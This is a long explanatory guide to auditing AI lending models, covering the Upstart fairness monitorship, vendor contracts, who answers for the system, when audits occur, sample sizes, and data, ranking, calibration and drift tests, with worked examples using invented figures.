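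Compliance with American discrimination law also depends on whether a lender could meet its business needs with a model that does less harm to the disadvantaged group. The monitor found an alternative that would probably have done so, but Upstart replaced the model under test before the monitor finished its analysis. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart use the same method on future versions, and the two then disagreed about how much accuracy a fairer model could acceptably lose.

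Suppose, with invented figures, that the current model scores 80 for accuracy, its true performance is plausibly between 78 and 82, and the fairer model scores 79. Under the monitor's method, the fairer model is acceptable because 79 falls within the current model's range. Upstart preferred to measure the difference between the two models directly. When both models are tested on the same loans, an unusually difficult batch lowers both scores, so much of the uncertainty cancels out. The difference might then be one point, give or take 0.4. On that comparison the fairer model is less accurate, and Upstart could reject it.

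Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether one model is more accurate than the other, but the monitor was asking whether the difference matters, which statistics alone can't settle. The monitor noted that some lenders tolerate a certain loss of accuracy before they rebuild a model, and that they can hardly call the same loss unacceptable when it comes from a fairer one. Upstart replied that its business depends on investors who are very sensitive to accuracy, including in predictions of early repayment. The monitor had found the alternative model essentially indistinguishable from the existing one on predicting default alone. It conceded that a court might still side with Upstart.

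The agreement did little to resolve this. It called for alternatives that "maintain" the model's predictiveness but did not specify how large a loss was acceptable. Upstart had promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, but the parties had also promised not to go to court to enforce the agreement. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the two organisations could end the arrangement and regain their right to sue over discrimination. The monitor could only publish its opinion.

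The monitorship still led Upstart to adopt nearly all the other recommendations, improve its fairness testing before each model update, and start searching for alternatives when the gap between groups is smaller than the usual rule of thumb requires. Upstart also said it had developed a better search method, but the monitor did not verify this. Outsiders can therefore see that the company's procedures improved, but not whether Black applicants now get more loans.

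The example lender's board can avoid the same deadlock by deciding, before the audit starts, how much accuracy it would give up for a given reduction in the gap. It should also name who makes the decision when the auditor and the lending department disagree, and give the auditor advance notice of changes to the model. In 2020 the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, had required such notice from Upstart, but the published monitoring agreement gave the monitor no equivalent right.

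### Models the lender did not build

Like any firm that buys a model, banks that lend through Upstart rely on software that another company designed and can change. Regulators still hold the firm using the software responsible. In Singapore, firms are accountable for AI in the services they deliver even if a third party developed, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). India's guidance and SR 26-2 cover vendor models too.

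During MAS's consultation, the securities industry association ASIFMA (2026) objected that Singapore's proposal was too broad. It argued that almost every supplier now uses some AI, so most of its members wanted the guidelines to cover only AI that a firm itself buys, not AI that suppliers use in their own operations. The objection has some merit, since a lender can't audit the software that its courier uses to plan routes. But a debt collector's AI might decide which borrowers to call and how often, and the lender's customers would suffer from its mistakes. MAS's final wording, as CNA summarises it, appears to cover the collector. A lender can rank its suppliers' uses of AI by their effect on customers, as it ranks its own, which would give the courier's software a low priority.

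A lender has most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. If the example lender buys its next scoring model, the contract should give its auditors:

- documents describing the model's purpose, design, development data and known weaknesses
- the vendor's own test results, broken down by type of applicant
- a copy of the system, or a test account, in which auditors can run as many applications as they need
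- a record of the inputs, output and model version for every decision about the lender's customers
- notice of any change, early enough to test the new version first
- the right to inspect code and training data under a confidentiality agreement, if other evidence points to a serious fault
- the same rights for the lender's outside auditor and its regulator, and against the vendor's subcontractors.

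EU law already helps with some of this. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. The AI Act's high-risk duties will also require providers to tell deployers about a system's accuracy and limitations. Elsewhere, a large vendor may refuse to negotiate with a small lender. Several of the vendor's customers can then jointly appoint one auditor and share the cost, which also spares the vendor separate inspections.

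Auditors can learn a lot without seeing any code. They can compare the model's past scores with what borrowers later repaid, as SR 26-2 recommends for vendor models. They can build a simple model from the lender's data and examine the cases where its results differ from the original model's. With a test account, they can enter the electrician's application twice, once as self-employed and once as salaried with the same income, and see whether the recommendation changes.

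Auditors can also use a test account to catch changes that the vendor hasn't announced. They could keep 200 representative applications and resubmit them every month. Suppose an update changes the outcome for 2% of all applications, which is about 200 of the lender's real applicants a month. The chance that none of the test applications changes is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so the auditors would almost certainly notice the update. This works only if the system normally gives the same answer to the same application, as most scoring models do.

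These tests show how the model behaves, but not always why. Without the training data, an auditor can't tell whether the vendor left self-employed people out of the data or included them and found them hard to predict. The auditor also can't rule out that the vendor's impressive test results came from loans the model had already seen in training. If a vendor will provide neither documents nor a test account, the lender would do better to buy a different model, because its own validators couldn't do their work properly either.

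### What an auditor needs to know

There is no widely recognised licence for auditing AI, as there is for auditing a company's accounts. Two sets of professional standards help, but neither shows that a particular person can audit a lending model.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers organisations that certify AI management systems. These organisations check a firm's policies, responsibilities and procedures against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate from a competent certifier is useful evidence that a vendor manages its AI in an orderly way. It doesn't prove that the vendor's scoring model is accurate or fair, so the lender shouldn't accept it in place of an audit.

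New global standards from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main international body, took effect in January 2025. They require an internal audit department to have the skills its work demands or obtain them from elsewhere. Auditors who check an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months are presumed to lack objectivity. This matters if the lender recruits auditors from its validation team, an obvious place to find people who understand the model. The department must also have an outside assessor review its quality at least once every five years.

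A single person will rarely know enough about modelling, lending, discrimination law and audit evidence, so the lender should set requirements for the team as a whole. Before hiring an outside auditor, it could also give candidates an old version of the model in which its validators had found the weakness with self-employed applicants, withhold the validators' report, and see whether the candidates find the same problem. The board would probably learn more from this test than from a list of certificates.

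### The executive who answers for the system

If something goes wrong, the firm normally answers for it first. In Massachusetts, the attorney general settled with a student lender over allegations that it had not tested its AI models for discrimination or properly overseen the process for overriding them. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations* describes failings of the company, not of any named manager. But when a whole company is responsible, each manager can believe that checking the model was somebody else's job.

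The UK deals with this problem through its Senior Managers Regime. A regulator must approve the people who hold a financial firm's most senior posts, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but only if it shows that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that post. Under the supervisory statement SS1/23, a bank should give one or more of these managers overall responsibility for managing model risk.

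Regulators can penalise managers who rely too readily on a supplier. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that locked many customers out of their accounts. Abarca had not made sure that TSB got enough assurance that its supplier was ready. The case did not involve AI, but an executive who accepts a vendor's word that a scoring model is fair takes a similar risk.

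Personal liability may also encourage executives to collect documents that prove they acted reasonably, whether or not those documents help customers. An auditor can check for this by asking the executive what the last audit found and what changed afterwards. An executive who has to pass the question to an assistant probably isn't overseeing the system.

Other regulators place responsibility higher up or spread it more widely. Tan reports that MAS expects boards and senior management to oversee AI risk, with clear accountability. ASIFMA had asked MAS to leave detailed work to committees and senior managers, and to allow a regional appointee who might not work in Singapore to serve as the senior officer for AI risk. EconoTimes reports that in India a board committee should approve high-risk models. Committee approval draws on several people's judgement but does not by itself identify who must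 act when an audit finds a fault.

At the example lender, the head of lending should answer for the loan-decision system, because that person can change how the department uses it and pay for repairs. The head of risk answers for validation, and the head of internal audit answers for the quality of the audit. The head of lending can correct factual errors in a draft audit report but can't change its conclusions. The audit committee receives the auditors' original wording along with the head of lending's response.

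| Task | Who does it | Who checks it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the system's inventory entry correct | Lending manager | Compliance staff | Head of lending |
| Decide the 2,000 referred cases a month | 20 loan officers | Compliance staff, on a sample | Head of lending |
| Monitor the system | Lending department's analysts | Validators | Head of lending |
| Validate the model | Validators | Internal audit | Head of risk |
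| Obtain documents and test access from a vendor | Purchasing and legal staff | Validators | Head of lending |
| Carry out the regular audit | Internal audit, with a hired modelling expert if needed | Outside auditor, on a sample | Head of internal audit |
| Appoint and pay the outside auditor | Audit committee | Full board | Chair of the audit committee |
| Correct the faults an audit finds | Lending manager | Internal audit | Head of lending |
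| Settle a dispute over a finding | Chief executive, with written reasons | Audit committee | Chief executive |

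## When audits take place and how many decisions they examine

The example lender's loan-decision system should be audited when it is first used, when it is materially changed, at fixed intervals, and after an incident or a pattern of complaints. If the policy required audits only at fixed intervals, the lender could replace the model in January and have no independent check of the new one until December. The fixed-interval audits are still needed because without them nobody would look for faults that develop unnoticed.

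### Before first use

Before the system goes live, an auditor can check whether the validators have finished, the loan officers know the model's weaknesses, the monitoring software works, and enough trained staff are available to take over if the lender has to switch the system off. The auditor can't yet see how officers treat the AI's recommendations when cases pile up, because the system hasn't handled any cases.

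The lender should therefore plan a second, shorter audit about three months later, when the AI will have decided some 24,000 applications on its own. By then an auditor can tell whether the decisions followed the lender's credit policy. Few borrowers default in their first three months, so the auditor cannot judge how well the model predicts repayment before the first yearly audit. The Reserve Bank of India's draft also calls for validation before and after deployment.

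**Use before validation.** If an American bank urgently needs a model before validation ends, the Federal Reserve and other agencies suggest in SR 26-2 that it limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. They also expect the bank to explain the model's limitations to the people concerned. *From compliance to value*, by the consultancy KPMG, calls these controls "strict", but the agencies set no deadline for finishing validation.

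Suppose the lender's vendor withdraws its scoring model at a month's notice, and validating a replacement takes ten weeks. During those ten weeks, setting a low cap on loan size or answering applicants more slowly would be safer than letting the new model approve loans alone and sending every refusal to an officer. If the AI would refuse 43% of the 8,000 applications it now decides each month, sending those refusals to officers would add 3,440 cases to their current 2,000, and each officer would go from about five cases a day to 13. Many officers would probably start agreeing with the AI just to clear the queue.

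The Indian draft adds two useful conditions for approving a model by exception. The firm should document its reasons and set a timetable for fixing the problems, and a board committee should monitor the model more closely in the meantime. The example lender could also let the permission lapse on a fixed date unless the audit committee renews it. It should also define "urgent" so that the term covers a vendor's withdrawal but not developers missing their own launch date.

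### After a material change

A material change is one large enough that evidence about the old system is of little use in judging the new one. Under the Indian draft, each firm sets its own threshold, and a model must be validated and approved again after a change that crosses it. Even a small change needs a documented impact assessment beforehand and an entry in a log.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, has a much more detailed definition for the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) divide changes to these models into three classes. A bank needs its supervisor's permission for a material change, must give at least two months' notice of a lesser one, and can report the rest afterwards. A fundamental redevelopment of the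 model or a fundamental change in the methods for quantifying risk is always material. Adding or reweighting a risk factor is material only if the change crosses a numerical threshold or significantly alters how the model ranks or grades borrowers.

The EBA's new list of material changes is shorter than the existing one because the number of requests had strained supervisors and delayed improvements to models. An audit policy can have the same problem. If the lender needs a ten-week audit before it can repair a fault, customers live with the fault for another ten weeks. For an urgent repair, the lender could test the new version on old applications, install it, and have the auditors examine it afterwards.

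The EBA's numerical threshold is less useful for an audit meant to protect customers, because it measures the fall in a bank's risk-weighted exposures (its loans and other exposures, adjusted for risk), which determine its minimum capital. Suppose that after a model update, a lender refuses 300 applicants it would have approved before, and approves 300 about equally risky applicants it would have refused. The capital requirement barely changes and the overall approval rate stays at 57%, but 600 of the month's 10,000 applicants get a different decision. The lender should instead run last month's applications through both versions of the model and count the decisions that differ.

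For the example lender, a workable definition would treat a change as material if it does any of the following:

- gives the system a new purpose or a new kind of customer
- replaces the model, or adds or removes a type of data
- alters the outcome for more than 1% of last month's applications, or for more than 1% of those in any group that the lender monitors
- alters who checks the AI's decisions or how much time they have.

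The 1% threshold is a judgement, and at this lender it means 100 people a month.

| Change | Material? |
|---|---|
| Developers rebuild the model with a new method | Yes |
| The model starts to use applicants' bank transactions | Yes |
| Developers refit the model on newer loans by the same method | Only if more than 1% of outcomes change |
| The lending manager raises the score an applicant needs for approval | Only if more than 1% of outcomes change |
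| The lender cuts its loan officers from 20 to 10 | Yes, because each would have 200 cases a month |
| A security patch leaves every outcome in the rerun the same | No |
| The vendor updates the model without notice | Yes, until a rerun shows otherwise |

The lender should compare each new version with the last one that auditors examined, not with the version just before it. Otherwise ten updates that each alter 0.5% of outcomes could together alter up to 5% without any of them crossing the threshold.

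**Silent updates.** The Reserve Bank of India's draft lists a provider's changes to a model's behaviour among the risks of relying on outside AI. The auditors' set of 200 test applications would catch many of these changes, but it is slightly too small to reliably catch one that alters 1% of outcomes. The chance that such a change alters at least one outcome in the set is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 300 applications, it is 95%.

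If the lender runs the test once a month, an update that causes wrong automatic decisions for 2% of applicants could affect as many as 160 people before the next test. A daily test would cut that to about eight and takes little effort, since software can run it. When the test finds a change, the auditors should first review the decisions made since the last test that found no change.

Some models also update themselves as new data arrives. Under the Indian draft, firms should define in advance which changes may happen automatically, justify them, and monitor such models more often. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a provider must repeat its conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but not for changes that it planned and documented in the original assessment. In its own audits, the lender should still treat a planned change as material if it alters too many outcomes.

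Investment firms that trade by algorithm have a simpler rule. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a person designated by senior management to review any material change to the live trading environment before it is made, in proportion to the size of the change. The firm must also tell the responsible traders and its compliance and risk staff about any change in what its systems do. The equivalent at the example lender would be telling the 20 loan officers, who might otherwise keep correcting for a weakness that the new version no longer has.

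### At fixed intervals

The American agencies' earlier guidance, issued in 2011, asked banks to review each model at least once a year, mainly to see whether it was working as intended and whether the existing validation was enough. SR 26-2 has no such minimum, as KPMG notes. The timing of validation now depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and the limits of the data.

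| Rules | What has to happen every year | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | Nothing specific | The bank decides |
| India: Reserve Bank guidance | A review of each model's risk class | The firm |
| EU: algorithmic trading | Self-assessment and validation, with an audit of the report | Risk staff, then internal audit |
| EU: banks' own capital models | A review of the rating systems and how the bank operates them | Internal audit or a similar independent unit |

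**India.** EconoTimes reports that the final guidance of December 2026 kept the yearly review of risk classes, with an earlier review if a trigger requires it. This review is much smaller than an audit, because a firm can confirm that a model still belongs in the top class without examining any loan files. The draft also required periodic validation, but each firm could choose how often to do it.

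The yearly review required by the European Commission's trading regulation comes closest to an audit in the full sense. It covers the firm's algorithms, the people who approve them, business continuity arrangements and compliance with the law. Risk staff write the report, the internal audit department audits it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies. It must also test its systems each year with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

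*Article 191 Internal Audit*, part of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, applies only to banks that calculate capital with their own models. It requires a review "at least annually" that includes the credit department's work and the estimates of default and loss. The EU amended the regulation in 2024, so a bank should check the current wording before copying it into a policy. The example lender is probably too small to be covered, but it could still audit the model and the credit department together.

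Those who favour risk-based intervals argue that a fixed timetable wastes the time of scarce experts. According to KPMG, the old American guidance often kept validators busy with models that posed no material risk. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) adds that banks, particularly small ones, had been applying the guidance more rigidly than the agencies intended. KPMG sells advice on the new regime and so has an interest in praising it, but the complaint is plausible, because a bank that must review 300 models a year has to finish more than one review every working day.

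The main argument for a fixed interval is that nobody has to ask for the audit. When the interval depends on risk, someone has to judge the risk, and the lending department may argue every year that little has changed. The judgement may also be out of date. For example, a fraud tool that once scored 6 on the lender's risk scale might since have started rejecting applications automatically, but its audit interval would still be based on the old score.

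The two approaches work well together if the fixed interval is the longest gap allowed between audits. The example lender could audit every top-class system at least once a year, audit the riskiest more often, and require the audit committee's written consent for any delay. The yearly audits can vary in depth. EU standards for banks' market-risk models, reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, call for validation at least annually. The first validation covers every method in the model, but later ones can focus on earlier findings and changes. The lender should ideally repeat the full examination every few years, because auditors who look only at old problems may miss new ones.

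Suppose a fault starts to harm 2% of the applicants whose cases the AI decides alone, or 160 people a month. The fault is equally likely to start at any time between checks, so on average it runs for half the interval before the next check.

| Interval between checks | Average time before the next check | People wronged on average | People wronged at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.5 months | 80 | 160 |
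| Three months | 1.5 months | 240 | 480 |
| One year | 6 months | 960 | 1,920 |

The table understates the harm, because it assumes that every check finds the fault and that the lender repairs it the same day. If each check has only an even chance of finding the fault, the average delay triples, and with yearly checks the fault harms 2,880 people. The Indian draft also allows three months after a validation ends for the report to reach the board committee or its delegate, and in that time the fault could harm another 480 people at this lender. A serious finding should go to the head of lending the day the auditor confirms it, before anyone writes the report.

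Whether quarterly checks are worth the money depends on how often such faults occur. Suppose each check costs $40,000, so checking quarterly instead of yearly adds $120,000 a year. If one such fault appears every year, the extra checks spare 720 people a wrongful refusal, at about $167 per person. If one appears every five years, the cost rises to about $833 per person. Many lenders would pay either amount to avoid wrongly refusing someone a loan, but the calculation overstates the benefit wherever automatic monitoring would have caught the fault. The quarterly checks should therefore concentrate on what software can't judge, such as whether a particular refusal was reasonable.

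### After an incident or a pattern of complaints

An incident is easy to recognise if the system approves a loan for a dead person or gives everybody the same score for a day, but a pattern of complaints can be hard to see. Most people who are refused a loan never complain, and few know whether the refusal was wrong.

Suppose one in 20 of the 160 wronged applicants complains, adding eight complaints to the lender's usual 40 a month. A monthly count that averages 40 typically varies by chance by about six (the square root of 40), so a rise to 48 would attract little attention. But if the fault affects only self-employed applicants, their complaints rise from the usual four a month to 12. The chance of 12 or more would be below one in a thousand if nothing had changed. The lender should therefore sort complaints by type of applicant and reason before counting them, and set in advance the count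 in each category that starts an audit.

A problem found at another firm can also justify an audit. If another customer of the same vendor finds that the model misreads self-employed income, the example lender's system probably has the same fault, and the lender should audit it without waiting for complaints from its own applicants.

In an audit after an incident, the auditor tries to establish when the fault began, which applicants it affected and why nobody noticed sooner. The audit should go back to the last date for which there is good evidence that the system worked, because the first complaint may have arrived months after the first wrong decision. At 8,000 automatic decisions a month, six months of possible harm means 48,000 decisions, which is more than the auditor can read, so the auditor has to choose which ones to examine.

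### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a **random sample**, a computer picks the cases, and every decision has the same chance of selection. The auditor can then calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the full set of decisions. Auditors can't calculate this for files that a lending manager picked, or that they picked themselves because the files looked interesting, since nobody knows how those files differ from the rest. If an auditor reads 50 complaint files and finds 20 wrong decisions, the error rate among all decisions could still be 1% or 10%.

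The auditor needs a complete list of applications to sample from. A list supplied by the lending department may omit applications that the system dropped halfway because of missing data, and those applicants may have the strongest grievances. The auditor should take the list from the system itself and compare the total with an independent count, such as the number of applications the website received.

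A **stratified sample** divides the decisions into groups and draws randomly within each. If automatic decisions have the same mix as all applications, with 70% from group A and 30% from group B, a random sample of 400 would include about 280 people from group A and 120 from group B. If the auditor wants to know as much about group B as about group A, it is better to draw 200 from each. Group B is then over-represented, so the auditor has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all automatic decisions. Suppose there are four errors among the 200 from group A (2%) and ten among the 200 from group B (5%). The raw error rate is 14 in 400, or 3.5%, but the weighted estimate for all automatic decisions is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 5%, or 2.9%.

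In a **targeted sample**, the auditor picks cases where errors are likely, such as applicants just below the approval score, unusual incomes, complaints, or decisions made in the week after an update. Suppose 10% of applicants are self-employed, and the model decides wrongly on 15% of them but only 0.5% of everyone else. The overall error rate is then about 2%. If the auditor reads 50 random files, there is a 37% chance that none contains an error. If all 50 files are from self-employed applicants, that chance falls to about 0.03%, and the files will contain seven or eight errors on average.

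Targeted sampling is much better than random sampling for finding a suspected fault, but the error rate it produces applies only to the cases the auditor targeted. The audit report should therefore list the two kinds of sample separately. If an auditor finds seven errors in 50 targeted files and one error in 50 random files, the combined rate of 8% is not a valid estimate for either the targeted cases or applicants as a whole.

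### How many cases to read

The right number of cases depends on what the auditor wants to establish. The calculations below assume random samples, and the last column assumes 30 minutes per file.

| What the auditor wants to establish | Cases | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| That fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong, if the sample contains no errors | 299 | 150 |
| An error rate of around 5%, to within two points | 457 | 229 |
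| An error rate of around 5%, to within one point | 1,825 | 913 |
| A difference between 60% and 55% approval in two groups | About 1,530 in each | 1,530 |

An auditor who checks 299 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If 1% of decisions were wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions were all correct would be 0.99ⁿ. Solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299. For other sample sizes, dividing three by the number of decisions checked gives nearly the same limit, so 100 decisions without an error support a rate below about 3%.

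Good systems often fail this test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted level, a sample of 299 will contain at least one error 78% of the time. One error means the auditor can't rule out a rate above 1%, but it doesn't prove that the rate is that high. An auditor who expects the occasional error should plan from the start to examine 473 cases and allow one error. Starting with 299 and extending to 473 only after finding an error gives a system a second chance to pass, so one with a 1% error rate would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

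A clean sample also provides weaker evidence about small groups. If 10% of applicants are self-employed, about 30 of the 299 files belong to them, and 30 clean files support only an error rate below 9.5%. The system could be treating the electrician and applicants like him badly without the sample showing it. These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who recognises only four in five can claim from 299 clean files that the error rate is below 1.25%, not 1%.

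If errors are fairly common, the auditor will want to estimate their rate. The standard error of a rate *p* in a sample of *n* cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. For an expected rate of around 5% and a margin of error of two percentage points, *n* = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² = 456.2, which rounds up to 457 cases. Halving the margin to one point requires four times as many cases. If the true rate turns out to be 10%, the margin from 457 cases widens to about 2.8 points.

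**Comparing two groups.** To distinguish 60% approval in one group from 55% in another, an auditor needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05², or about 1,530 cases from each group. This assumes the usual 5% risk of reporting a gap that is only chance, and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of five points (the test's "power"). A gap of ten points, between 60% and 50%, would need only about 385 cases from each group.

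Software can calculate approval rates across all applicants, so there is no reason for people to spend 1,530 hours reading files to learn them. The calculation matters when only a person can supply the answer, such as whether each applicant should have been given the loan under the lender's own credit policy. It also shows how many applicants a firm needs before a five-point gap in its monthly figures means much.

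The lender could spread the 299 files over a year by reading 75 each quarter, for a total of 300. If a fault wrongs 2% of applicants throughout a quarter, that quarter's 75 files have a 78% chance of including at least one wronged applicant. A fault that starts late in the quarter is harder to catch, but the next sample follows in three months instead of twelve. If all 300 files are clean, they still support the claim that the yearly error rate is below 1%, because the lender makes about the same number of automatic decisions each quarter. After a material change, the lender has to restart the count to make that claim about the new version.

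### When the firm is too small

A credit union that uses AI for 60 loan decisions a month could read all of them in about 30 hours, which would give it the month's error rate without sampling. Reading every decision is the best approach for many small firms, but large firms can't do it.

If reading every decision is too much work, the credit union can use a smaller sample than the standard formulas require, because the total is small and each file read removes a noticeable share of the uncertainty. To show that fewer than 1% of the year's 720 decisions were wrong, it needs a sample of 224 cases with no errors instead of 299. To estimate an error rate of around 5% to within two percentage points, it needs 280 cases instead of 457. These smaller samples support claims only about that year's decisions, so a claim about how the system will perform next year still requires the full 299 or 457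 cases.

Gaps between groups are harder to detect. With 100 applicants in each group, an audit has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is at least about 20 percentage points. A small firm that finds no significant difference has therefore learned little, and its audit report should give the smallest gap it could reliably have found. The firm can combine decisions from several years if the model and the applicants have stayed much the same. It can also ask the vendor for results from all the vendor's customers, although a model that treats people evenly across 50 lenders may not do so among one lender's farmers.

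Paired tests, such as entering the same application once as self-employed and once as salaried, are often more useful. Even if the firm has few customers, a single pair with different outcomes proves that employment status can affect the decision. An auditor could run fifty pairs in an afternoon. The tests can't show how many real applicants the model has treated unfairly, but the auditor can then read the file of every self-employed person the credit union refused that year, which might be no more than 30 files.

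## Checking the data, the model and its decisions

An auditor who reads 299 files can judge whether those decisions were sound, but needs tests on the lender's full data to find out whether the model ranks applicants well, whether the applicant pool has changed since validation, or why one group gets fewer loans than another. At the example lender, the validators and analysts run most of these tests. The auditors repeat the most important ones and find out who acted on the results.

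| Test | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trace inputs to their source | Wrong, missing or unauthorised data | Accurate data that stands in for a protected trait |
| Predict each applicant's group from the inputs | Whether the inputs reveal the group | Whether the model uses that information |
| Compare with a simpler model | Whether the complexity improves predictions | Faults that both models share |
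| Ranking power (AUC) | Whether riskier borrowers get worse scores | Predictions that are all too high or too low |
| Calibration | Whether predicted default rates match actual ones | Applicants the lender refused |
| Population stability index | Whether applicants' scores have shifted | A change in how scores relate to repayment |
| Ratio of approval rates | How far groups' approval rates differ | The reason for the difference |
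| Search for alternative models | Whether a similarly accurate model narrows the gap | Models nobody tried |
| Change the stated reason and rescore | Whether a refusal letter names something that mattered | Other reasons that mattered as much |

The Federal Reserve's guidance, SR 26-2, covers data quality, comparison with other models, back-testing and monitoring. It doesn't mention discrimination or refusal letters, so a lender that based its audit programme on the guidance alone would leave out every test that compares groups of customers.

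### The data

The auditors take a sample of applicants and trace a figure such as monthly income from the model's file back to the payslip, bank statement or credit bureau record. They should pay special attention to missing values. If 2% of 10,000 monthly applicants leave the income box blank and the software stores a blank as zero, the model scores 200 people a month as if they earned nothing. The auditors should also count errors separately for each type of applicant. The error rate could be 1% overall but 6% among the self-employed, whose income figures come from several documents.

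The auditors separately check whether the firm has permission to use the data in the model. They compare the consent wording, or the data vendor's licence, with what the model does with the data. For example, an applicant who lets the lender read their bank transactions to confirm a salary hasn't necessarily agreed to a model that scores their spending.

Auditors also need to know which outcome the developers trained the model to predict. If "default" means falling 90 days behind within the first year, a borrower who stops paying in month 13 counts as a success. Some lenders train a model on loan officers' past decisions instead of repayment, so it learns to copy those decisions, including any prejudice behind them.

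Deleting sex or ethnicity from the data doesn't prevent discrimination, because other inputs can carry nearly the same information. An auditor can test for this by trying to predict each applicant's group from the remaining inputs. If the predictions are accurate, the auditor checks whether each input still predicts default *within* each group.

Suppose 12% of borrowers in certain postcodes default, against 9% elsewhere, but in both areas the rate is 8% for group A and 14% for group B. The postcode then helps predict default only because it indicates which group an applicant is likely to belong to. Few inputs are this clear-cut. Income usually predicts default within both groups and also differs between them, so comparing default rates within groups can't settle whether using it is fair. Testing inputs one at a time can also miss a combination of inputs that indicates an applicant's group.

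American lenders are generally not allowed to ask personal loan applicants about their race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. The estimates are often wrong for individuals, and the errors tend to make a gap between groups look smaller than it is.

### Purpose, assumptions and a simpler model

Under SR 26-2, sound development generally begins with a clear statement of the model's purpose. The auditor compares that statement with how the lending department uses the model today. If the developers built the model for loans of up to $15,000 and the lender now offers $30,000, nobody has evidence that it works for the larger loans. The auditor also asks what evidence supported each main assumption and who checks that it still holds.

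Auditors can also build a simple scorecard to compare with the lender's model. The scorecard adds up points for perhaps ten facts about an applicant, and staff can work out the result by hand. If the lender's model ranks borrowers only slightly better, the lender can weigh the defaults this might prevent against the scorecard's advantages. The scorecard's points give exact reasons for a refusal, and a faulty input is easier to find in it.

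The auditor should also look at the applicants for whom the two models give different results. If there are 900 a month, a sample of their files will show what the complex model does differently. It may have found a useful pattern, or it may be rejecting self-employed people whom the scorecard would accept.

### Ranking power and calibration

A credit model should rank risky borrowers below safe ones and predict each borrower's risk accurately. A model can rank borrowers well and still predict their risk badly.

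The usual measure of ranking is the **AUC**, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. For example, if two defaulters scored 520 and 610, and three people who repaid scored 580, 640 and 700, there are six possible pairs. The model ranked all of them correctly except 610 against 580, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

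An overall AUC can hide poor performance on one group of borrowers. The lender's model might have an AUC of 0.78 for all borrowers but 0.60 for the self-employed, who make up only a tenth of the total. The auditor should therefore ask for the model's AUC for each type of applicant the lender monitors.

**Calibration** compares predicted default rates with actual ones. The figures below are for 10,000 invented loans, with 2,500 in each band.

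| Risk band | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2% | 2% |
| Second | 4% | 4% |
| Third | 8% | 11% |
| Highest | 12% | 18% |

The model ranks the bands correctly, so its AUC may look good. But in the highest band it predicted 300 defaults, and 450 borrowers defaulted. Chance would typically change the number of defaults by only about 16. The lender is charging these borrowers too little for the risk, or lending to people who can't afford the loan. For an insurer's pricing model, the same table would compare predicted with actual claims in each price band.

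**Back-testing** compares old predictions with later events. It is fair only on loans the developers did not use to build the model, preferably from a later period, because loans made in the same year went through the same economic conditions. It is also slow. If default means falling behind within twelve months, a back-test in December 2026 cannot include loans made after December 2025.

### Applicants who never got a loan

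The lender only learns whether applicants repay if it lends to them, and it refuses more than 4,000 a month. An AUC or a calibration table therefore measures the model only on borrowers, who are safer on average than applicants as a whole. If the model wrongly refuses most electricians, the repayment data will contain little evidence of the mistake, and a new model trained on that data may well repeat it.

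Developers often use **reject inference** to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, based on approved applicants who resemble them. This works only if the two groups are alike in everything that affects that behaviour, which the lender can't check from its own data. The lender can also buy credit bureau records of how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders. These records show real outcomes, but only for applicants who got a loan elsewhere, often on different terms.

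A small experiment gives better evidence. For three months, the lender could approve 100 applicants a month, chosen at random from those who scored just below the cut-off. If around 12% of the 300 loans defaulted, the lender could estimate the true default rate to within about 3.7 percentage points. If the average loan is $8,000 and the lender loses 60% of it on each default, the experiment would cost about $173,000 before counting interest from the people who repay. The lender should keep the loans small, because borrowers who default are harmed too. The experiment leaves out applicants far below the cut-off, whom no responsible lender would approve as a test.

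### Drift

Repayment data arrives late, so lenders also check whether this month's applicants still resemble the ones in the validation data. The usual measure is the **population stability index**. The analyst divides the validation scores into bands, then finds the share of validation applicants (*e*, the expected share) and current applicants (*a*, the actual share) in each band. The index is the sum of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) over the bands, where ln is the natural logarithm.

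| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| **Index** | | | **0.228** |

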